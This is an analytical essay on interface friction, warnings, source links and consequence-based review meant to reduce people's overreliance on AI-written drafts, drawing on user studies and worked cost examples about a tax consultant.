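Designers could make it harder for people to use an AI draft without checking it by adding friction (a deliberate delay or extra step) at three points. The consultant's AI could wait 30 seconds before showing her the memo. It could ask her what the tax rule is before showing its own answer. Or it could show the memo at once but require her to tick a box saying that she has checked the sources, or take some similar step, before she sends it.

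Only the question about the tax rule has a built-in check, because she can compare her own independent answer with the AI's. The wait and the tick box help only if they prompt her to check.

### Waiting for the answer

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, argue that the quick responses that suit a word processor may not suit an algorithm that advises on parole. They found that people were better at judging an algorithm's accuracy when it responded slowly. Park's master's thesis, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), describes how people used an algorithm's advice to make estimates in simple visual recognition tasks. When the advice came slowly, they followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less.

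If waiting had only made the advice seem better, people would have followed the bad algorithms more too. In interviews, participants said they often used the time to think about the task and compare the algorithm's estimation method with their own. Efendić and colleagues found that people trust slow algorithms less, but most of their participants only read about the delays, so they had no wait to use. A delay may therefore help mainly when people can do the task while they wait. The consultant can't work out a tax rule in 30 seconds, but she could start looking for the official text.

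A delay can also make an answer seem better without leading anyone to check it. Tan and colleagues found that people considered a chatbot's replies more thoughtful after a longer wait but didn't use them differently. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* warns that people who equate waiting with quality may trust slow systems more than they should. If the wait made the consultant expect fewer errors in her memo, she would spend less time checking it. Effort matching predicts that she would spend more time checking, since a longer wait suggests that more work went into the memo.

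*Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that when users watched answers being written, longer waits had no detectable benefit on their votes. Users judged the same answers more harshly when they appeared all at once than when they unfolded on screen, so the display mattered more than the time. Long waits also made users less likely to keep asking questions. Follow-up questions can expose a weak answer, so a delay could reduce useful skepticism.

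*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a delay during which a simulated AI did no extra work. When people's trust in the AI was low, they saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before its answer. The message didn't make their decisions more accurate or help them rely on the AI more appropriately.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Doctors sometimes use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied these "cognitive forcing functions" to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely think through each AI explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is.

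The study analysed answers from 199 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Each question showed a picture of a meal. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from about ten options, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from about ten more. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

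Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. The remaining participants used one of three forcing designs:

- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They had to make their own choice first, and could change it after seeing the suggestion.
- They had to wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

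| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best choice of both ingredient and replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

With forcing designs, people accepted the AI's wrong choices of ingredient less often, by 16 percentage points, but they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Overall performance didn't improve. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67% with a forcing design. People seem to have rejected slightly more good advice as well as more bad advice, although the small drop in accepting good advice could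 be due to chance.

If the gap is real, forcing becomes less useful as AI improves. If the AI were wrong on 5% of questions, the same rates would give 69% correct answers with an immediate suggestion and 65% with forcing. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if following bad advice did more harm than rejecting good advice, as it often does when the stakes are high.

The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another. People who had to wait 30 seconds saw the same suggestion and explanation as those who didn't wait, but the AI seemed to have worked longer. If the wait alone reduced overreliance, effort matching could be the reason. But people could also use the 30 seconds to form their own view, as Buçinca and colleagues intended, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

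Participants found the forcing designs more complex and, on average, trusted and liked them slightly less, though not significantly. People who did best when the AI was wrong tended to give the lowest ratings for trust and preference. Similarly, *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people generally preferred to avoid mental effort. A company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would probably drop the forcing designs.

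Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who scored high and low on "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% among high scorers. Among low scorers it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that forcing most helps the people who already do best. But when the AI was wrong, both groups found the right ingredient about three times as often with forcing as without it (29% vs. 8% for high scorers, and 26% vs. 9% for low scorers). High scorers clearly gained more only when they also had to choose the best replacement.

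### Whether the effect holds elsewhere

Forcing has not always worked in professional settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In another experiment it cites, people who saw only part of an AI's solution and had to work out the rest followed fewer wrong answers than people who got no explanation, but people who saw the complete solution did better still. A complete solution gives people more to check, much as the drawn path did in the maze experiments.

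Deciding first may not help people notice that an AI is getting worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment with 48 physicians, half of whom made their own assessment before seeing the AI's. The AI became less reliable during the experiment, but only three physicians in each group reported this without prompting. When asked directly about changes, ten of those who saw the AI's assessment first and eight of those who decided first said the AI had become less reliable.

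The possible benefit of forcing also depends on how often people would otherwise accept wrong answers. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, where people judged how likely defendants were to be guilty, only 25 of 150 accepted the AI's wrong assessment. That leaves fewer errors for an extra step to prevent than in the meal task.

Even where forcing works, a busy person may not have time for it on every decision. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) points out that following a correct recommendation saves time, so it makes more sense to slow people down when the task is difficult and the AI may be wrong. The consultant can easily say what she thinks the tax rule is before reading the AI's memo, but if she had to draft the whole memo first, she wouldn't need the AI's version.

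### Questions and pauses after the answer

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested friction on longer AI work, closer to the consultant's memo. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. After a first look, participants had to answer questions about the plan before their final verdict.

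One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one of the plan's steps. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". The researchers then read everyone's written feedback to see who had found the planted errors.

The assumptions group missed the fewest errors and the what-if group the most, and this was the only significant difference between groups. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions reduces overreliance most effectively. But no group differed significantly from the control group, so this comparison doesn't show that the questions were better than a "Proceed" button.

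A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, suggests that the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the control group, not more. But it also reverses the order of the other groups and makes the tasks with errors look easier than those without, contrary to the raw results. All of this would happen if the analysis had accidentally counted wrong answers as right, in which case it would support the assumptions question. Until someone settles this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

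Interviews with 12 other people offer a more direct sign of checking. They often went back to the source material while answering either kind of question, even if they had barely looked at the material before. One participant complained that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process", which is roughly the intended effect of friction.

Simply making people wait can help too. In *Adjust for Trust*, people answered science questions themselves, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. When their trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10, some had to wait ten seconds after seeing its answer. The wait reduced overreliance and made their final decisions more accurate, even though they had already answered on their own. Ten seconds may be enough to reconsider a science question but is too short to look up a tax rule.

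### Approving without reading

The most common forms of friction at work are simpler confirmations, checklists and attestations. A confirmation requires a second click before something happens. A checklist lists what to check, and an attestation is a declaration that the person has checked. A good checklist can help the consultant find errors faster by sending her straight to the citations and figures. An attestation can make her bear more of the loss, because she would have made a false statement if she hadn't checked. A bare confirmation doesn't help her find errors faster or increase her share of the loss.

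She can complete all of these without opening a source. Lawyers who sign a brief in a US federal court certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law, yet Feldman filed documents citing invented cases even after a written warning. One case doesn't show that attestations are useless. But a step is harder to fake if it requires something the user can get only by checking. For example, the software could require the consultant to paste in the sentence of the official text that supports the tax rule.

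Repetition weakens any step that people can complete automatically. If "approve" is almost always the right response, people learn to give it without reading the request, which psychologists call habituation. If five outputs in a hundred were important and one in ten contained an error, only one confirmation in 200 would involve an error in an important output, and people would get used to clicking through the other 199.

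Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains as they looked at repeated computer security warnings. Activity in the visual areas fell sharply by the second time people saw the same warning, but fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing. People do heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, found that Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about insecure connections but only about a quarter of warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites.

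Coding agents raise the same problem when they ask for permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests. The figure is consistent with habituation but doesn't prove it, because someone who read every request carefully would still approve 99.9% of them if only one in a thousand were harmful. To find out whether people read the requests, researchers could plant a few harmful ones and record how many people reject them.

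Help with checking may also lose its effect if people see it all the time. *Adjust for Trust* tested showing people short arguments against the AI's answer. These arguments reduced overreliance when they appeared only at moments of high trust, but generally helped less when they appeared every time. In one version of the task, people who always saw the arguments did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw them. The researchers suggest that people examine such arguments less closely when they always see them.

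### A minute on everything or 20 minutes on a few

Even if people never got used to a required step, it could be a poor use of their time. Suppose an AI assistant produces 100 outputs a day for the consultant, and five of them are consequential. As before, one output in ten is wrong, an error takes ten minutes to find on average, and her time is worth $80 an hour. An undetected error costs $1,000 in a consequential output and $10 in any other.

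Her firm could require one minute of checking on every output, or 20 minutes on each of the five. Either policy would take 100 minutes a day.

| | One minute on all 100 | 20 minutes on the five |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of her time | $133 | $133 |
| Expected loss if she checked none of these outputs | $595 | $500 |
| Share of errors she must catch to break even | 22% | 27% |
| Share she would catch, by the earlier formula | 10% | 86% |
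| Net value per day | −$77 | +$299 |

The 20-minute checks are justified if she catches one consequential error every seven or eight working days, and by the formula she would catch one about every two days. To justify the one-minute step, she would have to catch about two minor errors a day and a consequential one every nine days, but a minute is too short for that. Minor errors alone can't justify the step, because catching all of them would save only $95 a day.

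These figures assume that she spends the whole minute checking. If she gets so used to the step that she clicks through it in two seconds, it costs only about $4 a day but catches no errors. It could also do harm if her manager takes the clicks as proof that someone checked the work.

The one-minute step does better when errors are easy to find. If finding an error took one minute on average instead of ten, as it might when the only risk is an invented citation, she would catch 63% of errors and the step would be worth about $240 a day. The step also doesn't require anyone to know in advance which outputs are consequential.

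The 20-minute policy depends on that knowledge. Each consequential output that she fails to identify costs her about $86 in losses that a check would have prevented. But she could spend two minutes on each of the 100 outputs deciding whether it mattered and still come out slightly ahead, as long as she found the right five.

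## Warnings, stakes prompts and checks sized to the consequence

Spending 20 minutes checking each of five outputs works only if the consultant knows which five matter. Designers can give her information instead of slowing her down. A warning that AI makes mistakes may raise her estimate of the error rate, and a link to the tax rule helps her find an error faster. A reminder of what the client would lose if the memo were wrong raises her sense of the stakes.

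### The same warning on every answer

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the most familiar warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They gave 186 medical students three short cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other, and they could then change their answer. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

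This doesn't show that the students followed bad advice despite the warning, because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so the advice was never plainly wrong. The students also rarely took the advice. They gave it about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier studies, which left little room for the warning to reduce that weight. The estimate of the warning's effect is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with a warning that halves the odds of a change and with one that doubles them.

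A longer reminder had more effect in an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the US law school admission test and to estimate the contents of two jars of chickpeas or jellybeans. People answered alone, then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. For some, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their own problem.

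On logic questions where the advice contradicted their first answer, people without the reminder followed wrong advice 56% of the time and right advice 66% of the time. With the reminder, the figures were 44% and 71%. Neither change alone was statistically significant, but the ratio between the two rates improved significantly. The ratio didn't clearly improve for the jars. Final accuracy on the logic questions was about the same with or without the reminder.

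Participants were reminded to verify, but they had been asked not to use outside sources, so they could check only by thinking. Bo and colleagues also caution that people may learn to ignore a reminder that never changes.

The wording may matter too. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), cited by Villavicencio and colleagues, reports an experiment with 404 people. They relied less on the AI's wrong answers when those answers began with "I'm not sure, but...", while an impersonal phrase about uncertainty worked less well. If an AI uses such a phrase only when it is unsure, the consultant has a reason to check that memo more carefully. Most people already say that AI makes mistakes, and even if she knows that one memo in ten is faulty, a permanent warning gives her no reason to check one memo more than another.

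### Marking the doubtful part

Highlighting can show people which parts of an AI's answer to check. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to use a search tool built on GPT-3, an early language model, to find which delivery vehicle in each pair had more cargo space for its length. In the last of three tasks, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong figure.

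One group saw plain text, a second saw figures in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the other figures in green. In the last task, 26% of the plain-text group chose the right vehicle, compared with 53% of the red-only group and 58% of the group that saw both colours. The groups did about equally well in the first two tasks, where the tool was mostly right.

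Judging by the logs, highlighting seems to have worked by prompting people to look again. Among people whose first query in the last task asked for the whole comparison, 15 of the 31 who saw highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of the 19 who didn't see it. However, the researchers had given the tool the right measurements for every query except that first one, so asking again usually produced the correct answer. In ordinary use, an AI may repeat its mistake when asked again.

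Highlighting worked less well in two other studies. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, red words made people agree slightly more with the AI whether it was right or wrong. On the logic questions used by Bo and colleagues, highlighting reduced reliance on wrong advice but may have reduced reliance on right advice as well.

Part of the problem is that these marks show how likely the model was to write a word, not how likely the statement is to be true. A model can give the words of a false statement a high probability, which leaves them unmarked, and the reader may then take them as safe.

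Suppose software flags 80% of faulty memos and 10% of sound ones. If one memo in ten is faulty, 47% of flagged memos are faulty, but only 2.4% of unflagged ones are. With $1,000 at stake, the consultant should check a flagged memo for 36 minutes and an unflagged one for 6. That averages 11 minutes a memo instead of 20, with the same 1.3% chance that a memo goes out with an error. But if the software flags only 40% of faulty memos and she still trusts it to catch 80%, 3.8% of the unflagged memos will go out with errors.

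A label that gives the AI's confidence in the whole answer can also mislead. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. One of them took "high confidence" to mean that the AI had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. In the paper's experiment with 5,151 US adults, confidence and source labels slightly changed what people thought of a chatbot, but only until they learned whether its answer was right.

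### Links to sources

A link makes an answer easier to check but doesn't show whether it is likely to be wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to relevant web pages, both, or neither.

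The table compares links alone and explanations alone with the two highlighting tests just described. Each cell gives the share of answers people followed, first without the design and then with it.

| Design and type of question | Wrong answers followed | Right answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain words highlighted, logic | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52% |
| Uncertain words highlighted, medicine | 52% → 57% | 83% → 89% |
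| Explanation, general knowledge | 78% → 83% | 67% → 78% |
| Links, general knowledge | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% |

The logic figures cover only cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer, so the rows are not directly comparable. Within each row, only links improved both figures. Explanations made people follow Theta more often whether it was right or wrong.

Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, even people who opened one answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Some of that difference may reflect the kind of person who clicks. People who opened a link also spent about twice as long on the question.

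Links can change how people judge an answer even if nobody opens them. Some of Theta's users said that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers that had no links. An AI that invents its references could mislead such people.

Several users interviewed by Warren and colleagues wanted to see the relevant excerpt as well as the link. An excerpt would save the consultant from searching a long official text, provided the software copies it from the source. If the AI generates the excerpt instead, she is only comparing one AI output with another.

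### Describing where the AI fails

Designers can also tell people which cases the AI tends to get wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people, who had to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some had a simulated AI, and others had the AI and saw a description of its weakness on the 10 of 30 items where it did badly, such as a note that it confused two classes 80% of the time.

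People who had both the AI and the descriptions did better on the reviews and the birds than people working alone. But they weren't significantly more accurate overall on any task than people who had the AI without descriptions. Blanchard and colleagues suggest a stronger result in their review, where they credit the descriptions with improvements in all three tasks.

The descriptions clearly helped with two kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse on these than people with no AI, and the descriptions removed that disadvantage. But people did no better on the flagged hotel reviews, even though the AI was wrong on seven out of ten of them and there were only two possible answers. They may have doubted the AI without trusting their own judgement enough to overrule it.

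People seemed to rely on the AI more on items without a description, where it was right 95% of the time. So a specific warning may reassure people about everything it leaves out. If the consultant knew that her AI often missed recent changes to tax rules, she could look up the rule first and spend less time on the arithmetic. But spending less time there would leave her worse off if the AI were also bad at arithmetic and nobody had noticed.

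### Why the effect on right answers matters more as AI improves

The answers in the tests of highlighting and links came from GPT-3, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, which newer models have since surpassed. In the experiments on logic, medicine and general knowledge, the researchers made about half the answers wrong to study how people handled errors.

Suppose a better AI gave wrong advice only ten times in 100, and people responded to highlighting as they did on the logic questions. They would reject about two more pieces of wrong advice, but also about 13 more pieces of right advice. The estimate of 13 is uncertain, but a design that merely makes people more suspicious will do worse as errors become rarer.

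At work, people can sometimes check what they doubt instead of rejecting it. If the consultant doubts a correct figure, looking it up might take her a minute, but if she can't check it, she may throw out good work. Highlighting and warnings are therefore likely to be more useful when they come with a source.

### Saying what an error would cost

None of these designs mentions the consequences of a mistake. A stakes prompt does so when the user is deciding whether to accept an output. It could state the consequence ("A wrong tax rule could cost this client $10,000"), ask the user to rate the harm, or ask who would suffer it.

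By the formula, such a prompt helps if the consultant has underestimated the stakes or hasn't thought about them. Suppose $1,000 is at stake in the internal note whose tax rule ends up in a client's filing. If a prompt asking who will use the note leads her to find this out and check for 20 minutes, it is worth about $60. At five seconds per answer, the prompt is still worthwhile if it changes her mind once in 540 outputs, assuming she keeps reading it.

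A reminder of the stakes, like a warning about errors, does less for a checker who already knows them but doesn't bear the loss. Naming the client might still appeal to the checker's conscience.

An experiment by Warren and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. It varied whether the chatbot's answer concerned gardening, mathematics or medicine, a comparison that Blanchard and colleagues found missing from the studies they reviewed. People were skeptical of the medical answers regardless of their label. In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users, 79% said it was important to know when an AI was unsure about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday questions.

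This fits the idea that people respond to stakes, but the experiment measured people's opinions rather than how much they checked, and the topics differ in more than their stakes. A difference between topics also doesn't show that reminding people of the consequences would have any further effect, since most people already know that medical mistakes can be serious.

A more distant analogy comes from misinformation research. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand and their colleagues have asked people to judge whether one headline is accurate before deciding which other stories to share. People who get this "accuracy prompt" tend to share somewhat fewer false stories. This suggests that people sometimes care about accuracy but aren't thinking about it when they act, which could also be true of someone about to accept an AI draft.

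The analogy has limits. People can often tell that a headline is dubious without looking anything up, so the prompt may work by getting them to use what they already know. The consultant can't tell whether a tax rule is still in force by thinking harder about accuracy. An accuracy prompt also doesn't mention harm, so its success is weak evidence on whether naming a victim would work better.

The experiment proposed earlier, which gives people the same paragraph for different purposes, could be extended to test stakes prompts directly. Some people would see a stakes prompt, some a general warning and some no message. If the stakes prompt increased checking as much when an error would be harmless as when it would do harm, it would be working as a general warning and would waste time on minor outputs.

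### Letting the consequence set the check

An employer can also sort outputs by the harm an error would do and set the checks for each class, so that users don't have to decide how much to check. Many hospitals similarly require a second nurse to check a dose of insulin independently, but not a dose of paracetamol. A consulting firm could let staff send internal notes after a quick read, but require a second person to open every source cited in a client's tax memo.

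The firm should set the class before the AI writes anything, based on where the output will go, so that the AI's speed can't influence the amount of review. If a manager chose the class after seeing the draft, she might call a three-hour report "major" and a 20-second memo "routine", which would build effort matching into the firm's rules.

Each possible classifier has a weakness:

- The consultant knows what the memo is for, but she saves herself 20 minutes whenever she calls one minor.
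- Her manager has less reason to cheat but can't look at every output.
- An AI could read them all, but it may not know that a paragraph will end up in a client's filing. If it wrongly believes that a tax rule is settled, it may also rate the memo as routine.

A rule based on what people do with the text avoids some of these problems. For example, software could require the heavier review whenever someone attaches a document to an email to a client. This would also catch an internal note that was later copied into a filing, as long as the software recognised the text.

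Misclassifying outputs in either direction can defeat the scheme. In the earlier example of 100 outputs a day, checking the five consequential ones for 20 minutes each was worth $299. Putting one of those five in the light class lowers that gain by about $60. Putting a minor output in the heavy class wastes about $26, so 12 such mistakes a day would take four hours and cancel the whole gain.

As the stakes rise, it makes more sense to check a memo when in doubt. Skipping the 43-minute check on a memo with $10,000 at stake costs about $930 on average, while doing that check on a harmless memo wastes about $57. If those are the only two options, the full check is worthwhile whenever there is more than about a 6% chance that the memo has $10,000 at stake.

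A firm could estimate its own error rates by thoroughly checking a random sample of the outputs assigned light review. The sample would also reveal consequential outputs that someone had classed as minor, which heavy reviews cannot find because they only cover outputs classed as major. Planting known errors in outputs assigned heavy review would show whether the longer review finds more of them.

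### After an automated check

Software can take over some of the review. Fahn and Li give the example of Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs exactly. They also suggest that software teams move some checking earlier by writing the tests and constraints that code must satisfy. But they note that most work in organisations, such as strategy or policy analysis, depends on judgement and has no equivalent of Lean.

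Software can do some of the checking. For example, a program that looked up every citation in a legal database would have caught all the invented cases in Feldman's first brief.

But Fahn and Li warn that people may examine the work less carefully after an automated check. Villavicencio and colleagues measured something similar with their diagram of uncertainty scores, which might look to users like the result of a check. The diagram reduced clicks on links and cut the share of answers for which people searched the web from 34% to 25%. One participant said there was no need to verify because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

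Whether this matters depends on how good the automated check is and how good the user thinks it is. Suppose software corrects 70% of faulty memos, leaving 3% with an error. For a $1,000 memo, the consultant's best checking time falls from 20 minutes to 8, and the chance that the memo goes out with an error stays at 1.3%. If she believes the software corrects 90%, she won't check at all, and 3% of her memos will go out with an error.

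She would still come out ahead if she bore the whole loss herself, because her expected loss from errors would rise by about $17 a memo while she saved about $27 of her time. If the client bears the loss, the client pays for the extra errors and she keeps the saving. A firm that judged the software by its own costs could therefore count it as a success even though more faulty memos were reaching clients.

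Designers could limit the damage by stating exactly what the software has checked. If the consultant's screen shows "verified", she may assume that someone has dealt with the tax rule. She would know what she still has to check if it showed that all nine references exist but nobody has compared them with the text.
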